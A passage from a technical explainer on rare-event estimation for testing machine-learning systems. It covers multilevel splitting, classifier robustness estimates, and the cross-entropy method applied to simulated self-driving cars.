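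The algorithm also needs a stopping rule, because if no input fails, the level keeps rising without ever reaching the threshold. The running estimate can only fall, so Webb and colleagues stop and report zero once it drops below a chosen minimum.

This form of splitting requires that a case get the same score every time the tester runs it. If an agent acts randomly, the tester can meet this requirement by treating the random numbers behind its actions as part of the input.

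### What a run costs

In the worked example, each of the six factors contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N) = 9/N to the relative variance. The total is 54/N, and with N = 10,000 the relative error is √0.0054, or 7.3%. This figure is idealised because it holds only if the MCMC moves produce independent draws.

Those moves account for nearly all the computation, since the tester has to run the system again to score each proposed case. The first population needs no moves. If each copy gets 1,000 moves, each of the next five populations takes 10,000 × 1,000 evaluations, for a total of 50 million. Naive sampling would need 1/(0.0054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 185 million, evaluations for the same accuracy. So even at one failure in a million, splitting reduces the number of evaluations by less than a factor of four.

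The saving grows quickly as failures become rarer. The table keeps N, ρ and the number of moves the same.

| Failure probability | Levels | Relative error | Evaluations with splitting | Naive evaluations for the same error | Naive cost / splitting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 6.0% | 30 million | 2.8 million | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 7.3% | 50 million | 185 million | 3.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 9.0% | 80 million | 120 billion | 1,500 |
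| 10⁻¹² | 12 | 10.4% | 110 million | 93 trillion | 840,000 |

When a failure becomes ten times rarer, multilevel splitting needs one more level, which adds 10 million evaluations, while naive sampling needs almost ten times as many evaluations as before. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, splitting needs about 11 times as many evaluations as naive sampling.

These figures depend heavily on the number of moves. If 20 moves per copy were enough, the run for a one-in-a-million failure would take about a million evaluations, and naive sampling would take about 180 times as many. The tester usually can't know beforehand how many moves are enough.

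The choice of ρ matters much less. A smaller ρ means fewer rounds but makes each factor harder to measure. If every copy gets the same number of moves, the product of variance and work is lowest when ρ is about 0.2, but at 0.1 it is only about 10% higher.

### Replacing one case at a time

Guyader and colleagues studied a version that removes only the lowest-scoring case at each step. The new level is that case's score. A copy of another case takes its place, and MCMC moves the copy around above the new level. Every step multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, so if J steps bring the whole population to the failure threshold,

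p̂ = (1 − 1/N)^J

If the replacements are perfect independent draws, J has a Poisson distribution with mean λ = −N ln p. For a random case, let u be the probability that another random case would score higher. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The smallest of N such values has mean 1/N. Each step therefore advances the level by an average of 1/N on a logarithmic scale, and the distance to failure on that scale is −ln p.

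For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of a^J is exp(λ(a − 1)). Setting a = 1 − 1/N gives

E[p̂] = exp(−λ/N) = exp(ln p) = p

so the estimate is unbiased. Setting a = (1 − 1/N)² gives the average of p̂², from which the relative variance is

p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −ln(p)/N

For a one-in-a-million failure, replacing cases one at a time gives a squared relative error of 13.8/N, compared with 54/N when ρ = 0.1. Comparing the two at the same N overstates the advantage of the one-at-a-time version, because it makes more replacements. For the same 7.3% error, it needs about 2,560 cases and 35,000 replacements. At 1,000 moves per replacement, that is 35 million evaluations instead of 50 million.

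Its drawback is that the replacements must happen one after another, about 138,000 of them when N = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁶. Removing the 100 lowest cases at a time reduces this to about 1,400 rounds, and the tester can make the 100 replacements in each round in parallel. The relative variance rises only from 13.8/N to 13.9/N.

Guyader and colleagues tested their method on a false-alarm problem from the DVD industry. A false alarm occurs when a disc player detects a hidden watermark in an unmarked file. In 1997 an industry group asked for at most one false alarm in 400 hours, or about 7 in a million decisions, and manufacturers later advertised rates of one in a trillion. The researchers could check their estimates for a simple detector whose input was 20 random numbers, because its exact false-alarm probability was known to be 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

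They ran the algorithm 100 times at each population size, with 20 MCMC moves per replacement, and the spread of the estimates closely matched the formula. A run with 5,000 cases has a predicted relative error of 6.9% and takes about 2.4 million evaluations, while naive sampling would need more than 4 trillion. An older version, which kept the top three quarters of the population in each round, had a predicted standard error only about 8% larger, but its actual error matched the prediction only with at least 500 cases, whereas ten were enough for the one-at-a-time version.

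The researchers warn that this problem was extremely regular and that 20 moves would not always work so well. The detector has a smooth score and normally distributed inputs. Each move added a little random noise to an input and then shrank the result by the right amount, which leaves the normal distribution unchanged. The chain therefore only had to reject moves that fell below the current level.

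### When is the estimate unbiased?

The short proof above applies when the algorithm removes one case at a time. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased however many cases the algorithm removes in each round, under two conditions. Every replacement must be an independent draw from the input distribution restricted to scores above the current level, and the score must have a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero.

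In their proof, the level is the score of the best discarded case. Webb and colleagues instead use the score of the worst survivor, which adds an upward bias of roughly 1/(ρN) per round under the same conditions. In the worked example this bias is 0.1%, which is negligible compared with the error of 7%.

Continuity matters only below the failure threshold, so all failures can share one score. Ties below the threshold can prevent the algorithm from keeping its target fraction of the population. For instance, if half the population is tied for the highest score so far, no level will keep exactly the top tenth. If the score only separates failures from successes, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting becomes naive sampling.

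Independent replacements are harder to obtain than continuous scores, because a copy still depends somewhat on the case it came from after any finite number of moves. Bréhier and colleagues note that this dependence introduces bias and correlation, which disappear as the number of moves grows.

A tester can avoid the bias by fixing the levels in advance, perhaps from a separate trial run. The estimate is then unbiased even if the copies barely move, because random copying does not favour any survivor and the MCMC moves preserve the target distribution. But if the copies stay too close to where they started (poor mixing), individual estimates can still be very inaccurate.

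Cérou and Guyader divide the relative variance into two parts. The first is the idealised amount, here 54/N, which remains even with perfect moves. The second depends on how much a copy's chance of eventually reaching failure varies with where it started. They also show that, in large populations, adaptive levels give estimates as precise as the best fixed levels.

To see how large the second part can be, suppose only 1% of the cases above the first level lie in the region that leads to failure, and the MCMC moves never enter or leave it. About ten of the 1,000 survivors of the first round will be in that region. This number varies from run to run by about √10, or 32%, so the relative error of the final estimate is at least 32%, although the idealised formula still gives 7.3%. More moves would help only if some could cross the region's boundary.

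The same problem affects confidence intervals. For the one-at-a-time version, Guyader and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval from p̂·exp(−2√(−ln p̂/N)) to p̂·exp(2√(−ln p̂/N)). With a population of N = 10,000 cases and an estimate of one in a million, the interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.08 in a million. Its width depends only on the estimate and N, so it doesn't widen when the copies mix badly.

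### Splitting a run partway through

Kahn and Harris's original form of splitting suits failures that develop over time. When a run reaches a checkpoint, the tester saves the system's state and continues from it several times with fresh randomness. This method doesn't need MCMC because each continuation follows the system's ordinary behaviour.

Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses across a room, and the glasses slide off when the tray's tilt reaches 30°. The checkpoints are tilts of 10°, 20° and 30°.

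| Stage | Runs or continuations | Number that reach the next checkpoint | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 10° | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 10° to 20° | 1,000 (20 from each of 50 saved states) | 40 | 0.04 |
| 20° to 30° | 1,000 (25 from each of 40 saved states) | 30 | 0.03 |

The estimated failure probability is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.03, or 6 in 100,000. Each original run could have led to 20 × 25 = 500 continuations, so the 30 failures are out of 500,000 possible outcomes, which gives the same estimate. The tester simulated only 3,000 runs and continuations. If the outcomes at each stage were independent, the relative error would be about 27%. Naive sampling would need about 220,000 full runs to reach the same error, and 3,000 full runs would most likely contain no failure at all.

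In practice the error is larger, because the 20 continuations from each saved state share the same history up to that point. Suppose the robot was standing still in most of the 50 saved states but turning quickly in three, and only those three are likely to lead to a fall. Almost all the failures will then come from those three runs, and the estimate will depend heavily on whether the original 1,000 happened to contain one, three or six such runs.

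This would not happen with an ideal score, which Bréhier and colleagues show is the probability of eventually failing from the current state (called the committor function in molecular dynamics). Two states with the same score would be equally likely to lead to failure, so it would not matter which of them the tester copied. But anyone who knew this function could get p by evaluating it at the start of the run, and would have no need to sample. An approximation can still be useful. The failure predictor described earlier estimates the same quantity for starting conditions, so a version trained on states from the middle of runs could serve as a score.

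A bad score makes the estimate less precise but need not bias it. With fixed checkpoints, continuing each saved run 20 times and counting each result as one twentieth leaves the average unchanged. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends this result to adaptive levels in discrete-time simulations. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) reports that existing programs for continuous-time processes generally give biased estimates. A program that checks the process only at intervals can miss the exact moment when it crosses a level.

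The simulator has to be able to save its complete state and restart from it. For the robot, that includes its tilt, its speed, the positions of the glasses and anything held in its controller's memory. If the saved state left out the speed, the continuations would no longer follow the original system. Corso and colleagues point out that some testing algorithms need to advance a simulation by one step from a given state, which is impossible if the tester has no access to the state of the environment. If a simulator can't restart from a saved state but lets the tester choose its random numbers, the tester can replay the run up to the checkpoint and change only the later numbers, though this means simulating the beginning again each time.

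Some randomness must also remain after the checkpoint. If the starting conditions determine everything afterward, all 20 continuations will be identical, and the tester has to use the MCMC form to vary the start instead. The robot's continuations can differ because its motors and sensors are noisy. In a language model, the randomness comes from choosing each word or part of a word, so researchers have applied the same idea to partly written answers.

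## What did splitting reveal about neural network classifiers?

Neural network classifiers suit splitting well because they always give the same output for the same image, take a tiny fraction of a second to evaluate, and produce outputs that can serve as a score. Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate how likely random noise is to change a network's answer. Formal verification had determined only whether any change within a given range could do so.

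### The measure, the score and the stopping rule

The failure probability p is the probability that random noise changes the network's answer on an image it originally classified correctly. The noise shifts each pixel by up to ε in either direction, with all shifts in that range equally likely. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 allows shifts of up to a tenth of the full range. The value of p depends on both the image and ε.

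Before it answers, a classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The score is the margin between the strongest wrong class and the right one:

s(x) = (highest logit among the wrong classes) − (logit of the right class)

Suppose a classifier gives a handwritten 3 a logit of 9 for "3", 6 for "8" and less than 6 for every other digit. The image's score is 6 − 9 = −3. Noise that raises the score to −1 brings the image closer to failure, and the classifier's answer changes when the score reaches zero.

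For some images, no noise in the permitted range changes the classifier's answer. In these cases, the run stops once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set this minimum at exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 rounds to reach when a tenth of the cases survive each round.

A non-zero result comes with misclassified images, so it proves that the network can fail. A zero result suggests that p is below the minimum, but this is weaker evidence because the MCMC moves may never have reached the failures.

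### Checking the method against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network small enough that formal verification could establish the right answers. The network has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. The dataset lists 500 properties that the network should satisfy, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. With 10,000 cases, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 moves per copy, splitting correctly identified which of the 500 could be violated. Naive sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172. By the rule of three, each of those eight probably has a failure probability below 3 in 10 billion.

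A splitting run typically took about 3 seconds and a naive run about 3 minutes. This comparison overstates splitting's advantage on the more common violations, because the naive runs were far more accurate than they needed to be to match splitting. For a violation with probability 10⁻⁴, about 3 million naive draws would have matched splitting's accuracy, and at the same speed they would have taken a twentieth of a second. At 10⁻¹⁰, however, naive sampling would need more than five hours to match the accuracy of a splitting run that takes a few seconds.

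The researchers also varied the settings on properties whose violations were common enough to check the estimates by naive sampling. Changing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 did not visibly change the average estimate. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 introduced a bias, although in theory a larger ρ lowers the variance. The number of moves hardly mattered at ρ = 0.1 but mattered a great deal at the larger values. This is probably because a larger ρ requires more rounds, which lets errors from incomplete mixing accumulate. A one-in-a-million failure takes 6 rounds at ρ = 0.1 and 20 at ρ = 0.5. These checks covered only violations more common than about 3 in 10 million, so they provide little evidence about the rarest ones.

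### Larger networks and images

The next tests used three standard sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds). The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-100, the researchers used a DenseNet, a much deeper network with about 2 million parameters.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
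| Input numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Cases in the population | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Most moves per copy | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Naive draws per estimate | 5 billion | 5 billion | 5 million |
| Time per naive estimate | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Time per splitting estimate | a few minutes | a few minutes | 5–15 minutes |

Splitting agreed with naive sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two methods. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptably accurate estimates and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. More moves were necessary on CIFAR-10, which has four times as many input dimensions, and for rarer failures.

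The DenseNet population was limited to 300 images because no more fitted in memory at once. Even with perfect mixing, a population of that size gives a relative error of about 42% when estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two networks whose failure rates differ by a third.

For the rarest failures, where naive sampling finds nothing, the evidence that the estimates are accurate is that they stabilized as the number of moves grew. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because estimates can also stabilize when all the copies are stuck in the wrong region.

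### What changed during robustness training

Webb and colleagues then followed an MNIST network through training meant to make it robust. They used a method that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018. It computes a region guaranteed to contain every output that a permitted shift in the input could produce, then trains the network on the worst point in that region. The network had 100 rounds of ordinary training, then 100 rounds with this method, and the permitted shift rose from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of those. They estimated p for 50 test images at three noise levels.

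The robustness training targeted shifts of size ε = 0.1, but the network was already robust to these on most images before that training began. The training improved robustness at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 rounds, so training against small shifts eventually made the network more vulnerable to larger ones. Robustness also varied widely between images, and one image remained vulnerable at ε = 0.1 even at the end of training.

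The Wong and Kolter method can also issue a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted noise changes the answer for a given image. Certificates could not have revealed the decline at 0.3, because the calculation ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before round 32.

### Bounds from above and below

A certificate checks a region larger than the true set of outputs, so it can reject a robust image but never passes one that isn't robust. Splitting rejects an image only after finding a failure, so its rejections are always right, but it may pass an image whose failures are too rare or too hard to find. The share of images that are robust therefore lies between the share with a certificate and the share that pass splitting.

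Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) measured both bounds on MNIST in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, using the DeepPoly certificate. The last column is the difference between the two bounds.

| Largest shift per pixel | Certified robust | Passed splitting | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 17% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 35% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 65% |
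| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 63% |

At a shift of 0.06, neither method can settle the matter for about two thirds of the images.

Tit and colleagues used splitting as a pass-or-fail test, which takes much less computation than estimating p. They used a population of two cases and replaced one at a time. If p were 10⁻³⁰, the population would take an average of 138 replacements to reach failure. If it hasn't reached failure after 167, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻³⁰, provided the replacements are independent. With 50 moves per replacement, this takes 8,350 evaluations. Two cases are too few to estimate p itself, since a typical run would give an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴² when the true value was 10⁻³⁰.

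They also compared this test with a complete verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved safe and gave a verdict on 6 that the verifier could not settle. It also passed 9 cases that the verifier had found unsafe, with the same result in each of ten runs.

Tit and colleagues attribute the two cases to a probability threshold that was not low enough, but the threshold was already 10⁻⁵⁰. The networks have five inputs, so a box-shaped region with that probability would span only a ten-billionth of each input's range. Unless the unsafe regions are extremely thin, it is more likely that the search climbed towards a peak in the score where the network was still safe, and stayed there.

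### Does a rare failure matter if someone is looking for it?

A deliberate attacker needs only one bad input and can search for it rather than draw at random. An image with p = 10⁻³⁰ is safe from noise in practice, but an attacker may still find the failure in seconds. Webb and colleagues accept that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. They also note that their method may miss failures whose probability is below its minimum or exactly zero.

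The objection is especially strong for images, because a large region can have a tiny probability when there are many inputs. Suppose the failures of an MNIST image filled a box covering 90% of the permitted range of each of its 784 pixels. The box would have probability 0.9⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³⁶, which is low enough to pass the test in the table above.

Attackers can also choose the direction of a change. If failure lies a distance a away in one particular direction, an attacker needs a change of length a. With d inputs, random noise of length r moves only about r/√d in that direction, so the noise must be about √d times as long as the attacker's change, or 28 times for MNIST. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, cite theory and experiments that found a ratio of this order in neural networks too.

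Webb and colleagues reply that many failures arise by chance, and that for many applications a network with no failures is unrealistic, or too large to verify. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) developed this argument into a measure of risk for a whole network. The reply is sound for sensor noise or bad weather, but it gives less reason to use splitting than one might expect. If one image in 1,000 fails for 10% of noise samples, the average failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, however robust the other 999 are. As Tit and colleagues point out, such fragile images dominate the overall rate, and naive sampling can measure it. Splitting is needed when the question concerns a particular input, or when even the most fragile inputs rarely fail.

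### Using the inside of the network

Random moves become less effective as the number of inputs grows, since few of them raise the score. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train a neural network, can supply better directions because it also gives the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

A hard cutoff at each level gives the gradient nothing to work with, so in their 2023 paper Tit and colleagues replaced it with a gradual penalty. Let V(x) be the amount by which the score of case x falls short of failure, or zero if x fails. Each population then follows a distribution proportional to

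π(x) exp(−βV(x))

At β = 0 this is the input distribution π. As β grows, inputs far from failure become less probable, until only failures remain. The average of exp(−βV(x)) over π, written Z(β), starts at 1 and approaches p. The tester can therefore estimate p as a product of ratios between successive values of Z, much as ordinary splitting multiplies the fractions of samples that pass each level.

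On an MNIST network with ε = 0.15, Webb and colleagues' method needed at least 500 moves per copy to agree with a long reference run, and with fewer moves its estimates were too low. The gradient version needed only 10 moves per copy, though each took more computation, and its estimates varied much less. Because the reference run also used the gradient version, the researchers tested both versions on a simple linear model whose true failure probability was known. On that model, the gradient helped a little at p = 10⁻⁶ and a lot at p = 10⁻¹².

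The most worrying result came from an image in ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, given to ResNet18, a network with 11 million parameters. The original splitting method returned zero even with the largest populations and most moves tried, while the gradient version found failures. A tester relying on the original method would have called the image robust. The gradient explains only part of the difference, because a version with the gradual penalty and random moves also found failures, though its estimates varied more. The populations were also small, with at most 512 cases.

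*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an adversarial attack to find vulnerable regions, then concentrates importance sampling on them. This gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. If the attack found only one of several failure regions, the estimate would also be too low.

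Program analysis offers a way to avoid overlooking regions where a network fails. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked how often a network gives very different outputs for pairs of similar inputs drawn from real use. Their algorithm first uses abstract interpretation, a technique for reasoning about all of a program's possible behaviours, to mark out every region that might contain such pairs. It then uses importance sampling to estimate how much of each region they occupy.

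Everything outside the marked regions is proven safe, so the sampler cannot miss a failure there. However, the analysis may mark almost the whole input space for a large network, and the 2019 paper reported no experiments. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) takes a related approach, computing bounds for parts of the input space and splitting any part where the bounds are inconclusive. *PROVEN* (2018) adapted existing worst-case certificates to random noise with almost no extra computation, and could certify larger amounts of noise by accepting a small risk of failure.

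### The choice of noise

By 2025 probabilistic robustness had become a field of its own, with a standard benchmark, *PRBench* (2025), and an overview, Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025). The overview discusses how hard it is to turn results about a network into claims about the safety of a whole system. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the measure and margin score of Webb and colleagues to train networks as well as test them.

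Much of the recent criticism concerns the choice of noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that work since 2018 has assumed a known distribution, which testers rarely have. Wang and Zhang's team instead searches for the distribution that causes the most errors within a permitted range. With shifts of up to 16/255 per pixel, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its correct answers 97% of the time under uniform noise, 76% under the learned noise and 0% under a strong attack. The gap of about 21 percentage points between uniform and learned noise is far larger than the sampling error in a good estimate.

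They prove that robustness to the worst permitted noise is at most the robustness to any particular permitted noise, and at least the robustness to an attacker. If every noise distribution is allowed, the worst one puts all its probability on a single bad input, which makes it equivalent to an attacker.

However, their search did not find the worst noise. It reached 76% with noise that could depend on both the image and its correct class, but noise that could depend only on the class lowered the figure to 65%. The first kind includes the second, so a complete search would have reached 65% or lower. A tester who treats 76% as a cautious estimate would therefore be too optimistic.

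In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed learning the score. They trained a network to separate failures from successes on MNIST and scored new cases by how close they came to the failures. Their estimates had average errors 400 to 500 times smaller than those of a conventional splitting method, which overestimated the failure probability by a factor of 2.4. They attribute the overestimate to badly placed thresholds. The average failure probability was about 4 in 1,000, which naive sampling can measure easily, so the experiment does not show how well a learned score works on rare failures. Classifiers already have a natural score, the margin, so learned scores are likely to be more useful for systems that lack one.

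The same paper proves that, under its assumptions, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of being more than 20 times too high. For safety, the more important guarantee would be that the estimate is not too low. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, Bousquet (2024) argues that certifying a critical system requires an upper limit on p that holds for the number of tests run. He finds that such limits remain hard to obtain when testers replace a system that is slow to run with a faster model of it.

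## How does the cross-entropy method learn where to sample, and what did it show about driving systems?

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of failure and produces a set of failing cases, but it gives no formula for drawing more of them. The cross-entropy method learns one by repeatedly refitting a simple proposal distribution to the most dangerous cases it has drawn. In 2018 researchers used it to estimate how often a simulated self-driving car comes within a fraction of a second of a crash. Later tests of driving systems used splitting or combined ideas from both methods.

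### Choosing the closest proposal

Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher, published the forerunner of the cross-entropy method in 1997. It estimated the probability of rare events in complex networks by searching for the proposal that gave the estimate the lowest variance. This search generally requires complicated numerical optimisation, as De Boer, Kroese and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (2005). Rubinstein soon switched to another criterion, cross-entropy, for which a single formula often gives the best proposal.

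The target is the ideal proposal described earlier, the input distribution restricted to failures:

q\*(x) = π(x) c(x) / p

Since p is unknown, the cross-entropy method takes a simple family of distributions, such as all normal distributions with variance 1, and looks for the member q that is closest to q\*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q\*, q) = Σ q\*(x) ln[q\*(x)/q(x)]

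This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q gives little probability to cases that are common under q\*. For the invented car that crashes on ice and in fog, q\* draws ice two thirds of the time and fog one third. A proposal that draws each a quarter of the time has a divergence of 0.75. If the tester cuts the probability of fog to 0.0001 and adds the difference to ice, the divergence rises to 2.9, and with no fog at all it is infinite. The criterion therefore penalises a proposal that overlooks a kind of failure, but a tester who has never drawn a foggy case cannot calculate the penalty.

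The unknown p drops out of the calculation. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so

D(q\*, q) = Σ q\*(x) ln q\*(x) − Σ q\*(x) ln q(x)

The first sum does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising Σ q\*(x) ln q(x), which equals

(1/p) Σ π(x) c(x) ln q(x)

Since 1/p only multiplies the whole expression, the same q is best whatever p is. The tester can estimate the sum by importance sampling, with N cases drawn from any current proposal and given their importance weights w. The new proposal is the q that maximises

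Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ) ln q(xᵢ)

This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, applied only to the failing cases and with each case counted w times. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, ln q(x) is −(x − μ)²/2 plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ = Σ w c x / Σ w c

which is the weighted average of the failing cases. De Boer and colleagues note that the same formula holds for every natural exponential family, a large class of standard distributions.

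### Raising the threshold

The formula requires some failing cases, and a batch drawn from the input distribution will probably contain none. The method gets round this as splitting does, by starting with an easier threshold:

1. Draw N cases from the current proposal, which in the first round is the input distribution, and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that a fraction ρ of the cases reach it. If that would put it above the failure threshold, use the failure threshold.
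3. Refit the proposal to the cases that reached the threshold, using their importance weights.
4. Return to step 1 unless the threshold was the failure threshold.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate of p.

De Boer and colleagues recommend a ρ between 0.01 and 0.1.

Suppose the input is one number X from a standard normal distribution, and failure means X ≥ 4. The true probability of failure is about 3.2 in 100,000. The proposals are normal distributions with variance 1, so the method only has to learn the mean. With ρ = 0.1 and batches large enough to make sampling error negligible, the method takes three rounds.

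In the first round, the top tenth of the draws lie above 1.28 and average 1.75. The second batch comes from a normal distribution with mean 1.75, and its top tenth starts at 3.04. The weights now matter because the proposal draws large values more often than the original distribution does. A draw at 3.04 has a weight of 0.023 and a draw at 4 has a weight of 0.004, so the draw at 3.04 counts more than five times as much. The weighted average is 3.32, compared with 3.51 unweighted. In the third round, the top tenth would start at 4.60, which is past the failure threshold, so the method uses 4 instead. The new mean is 4.23, the average value of X among failures.

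| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Variance per draw, divided by p² | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive sampling) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| 1.75 | 1.2% | 93 | 9,300 |
| 3.32 | 25% | 6.6 | 660 |
| 4.23 | 59% | 4.5 | 450 |

The final proposal needs 7,000 times fewer draws than naive sampling. If each of the three rounds of fitting uses 1,000 draws, the total is about 3,450, which is about 900 times fewer than naive sampling. The variance doesn't reach zero because no normal distribution has the shape of q\*, which stops abruptly at 4. Rubinstein's original criterion would have given a mean of 4.12, but this reduces the variance by less than 1%, so the simpler formula works almost as well here.

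De Boer and colleagues tried the method on a network of five links with random lengths. The rare event was that the shortest route between two points was at least 2 units long. Five rounds of 1,000 draws and a final batch of 100,000 gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. The final batch took 3 seconds, while naive sampling took 100 million draws and almost two hours to reach the same error.

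Without the weights, the same procedure is a popular optimisation method. If the threshold in the normal example kept rising and every case counted equally, the mean would climb by about 1.75 each round indefinitely, which is useful for finding the most extreme case. For estimation, the weights keep the proposal tied to the original distribution, so it favours the failures most likely to occur in use.

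### The simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a far larger problem in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. In their simulator, the car under test drove along a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars. They tested two driving policies, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding) and one that steered from camera images.

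The failure probability depends on how the other cars behave, so the researchers learned a model of human driving from recordings of highway traffic. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one neural network produces driving actions, a second is trained to distinguish them from the recordings, and the first is trained to make that harder. They trained several driving networks and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives the surrounding cars a driving style. Each simulated case also has random starting positions, angles and speeds for the cars, for a total of about 500 dimensions.

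The score is based on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two cars would hit each other if they kept their current speed and direction. The lower this time gets during a run, the more dangerous the run is rated. The method can therefore learn from near misses long before it samples a crash.

For the lidar policy, the fitted proposals generated 3 to 10 times as many dangerous cases as naive sampling and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. The table gives estimates per million runs, with standard errors, for the best setting, ρ = 0.01.

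| Minimum time to collision | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Naive, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds or less | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 seconds or less | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 seconds or less | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 seconds or less | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the rarest threshold, the standard errors imply that the cross-entropy method's variance was about 2.5 times lower than that of naive sampling with the same number of runs. This figure is uncertain because the naive sample of 100,000 contained only two such events. At the 0.20-second threshold, there was no improvement.

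This comparison also leaves out the runs used to fit the proposal. For the lidar policy, fitting took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or half a million. If naive sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its variance would have been six times lower, enough to cancel most of the reported gains. Fitting was therefore hardly worth the extra runs for a single estimate of this size, but it would be worthwhile if the tester then drew a much larger final sample.

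The method was more efficient on the camera policy. The researchers reused the settings from the lidar policy, fitted the proposal with only 20,000 runs and drew a final sample of 50,000. The proposal generated up to 18 times as many dangerous cases as naive sampling. At the three thresholds with the rarest events, which had probabilities of roughly 1 to 4 in 10,000, the variance of the estimates was 4 to 8 times lower than with naive sampling, or about 3 to 6 times lower after counting the fitting runs.

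Worryingly, the cross-entropy estimate was below the naive one in seven of the eight comparisons across the two policies. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons aren't all independent, but in two of them the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. A few heavily weighted cases that most samples miss, like the fog in the earlier example, could explain the low estimates.

The fitted proposal also helps explain how the car fails. It placed the other cars so that they boxed in the car under test, and it made the cars behind it 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes. O'Kelly and colleagues attribute these to measuring time to collision from the centre of the car, so that a collision from the side could reach a lower value than one from the front or rear.

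### Why the highway gains were so small

In the toy examples, the cross-entropy method reduced the work by a factor of hundreds or thousands, for events about as rare as those on the highway. Driving tests with only a few variables have shown similarly large gains. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, studied a car cutting in front of another, using only the speed of the car cutting in and the gap it leaves as variables. Their sampler was around 10,000 times faster than naive sampling but only 33% faster than the cross-entropy method, so the cross-entropy method alone must have achieved most of that speedup.

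The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. With ρ = 0.01 and batches of 5,000, each round on the highway fitted more than 400 parameters to about 50 cases, whereas De Boer and colleagues advise using more cases than parameters. O'Kelly and colleagues also kept the proposal close to the original distribution, allowing the mean of each of the 404 network weights to move by at most 0.01. This kept the traffic reasonably human-like and the importance weights numerically stable, but it limited how much the proposal could increase the frequency of crashes. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) examines how cross-entropy fitting behaves in high dimensions, which is still a research question.

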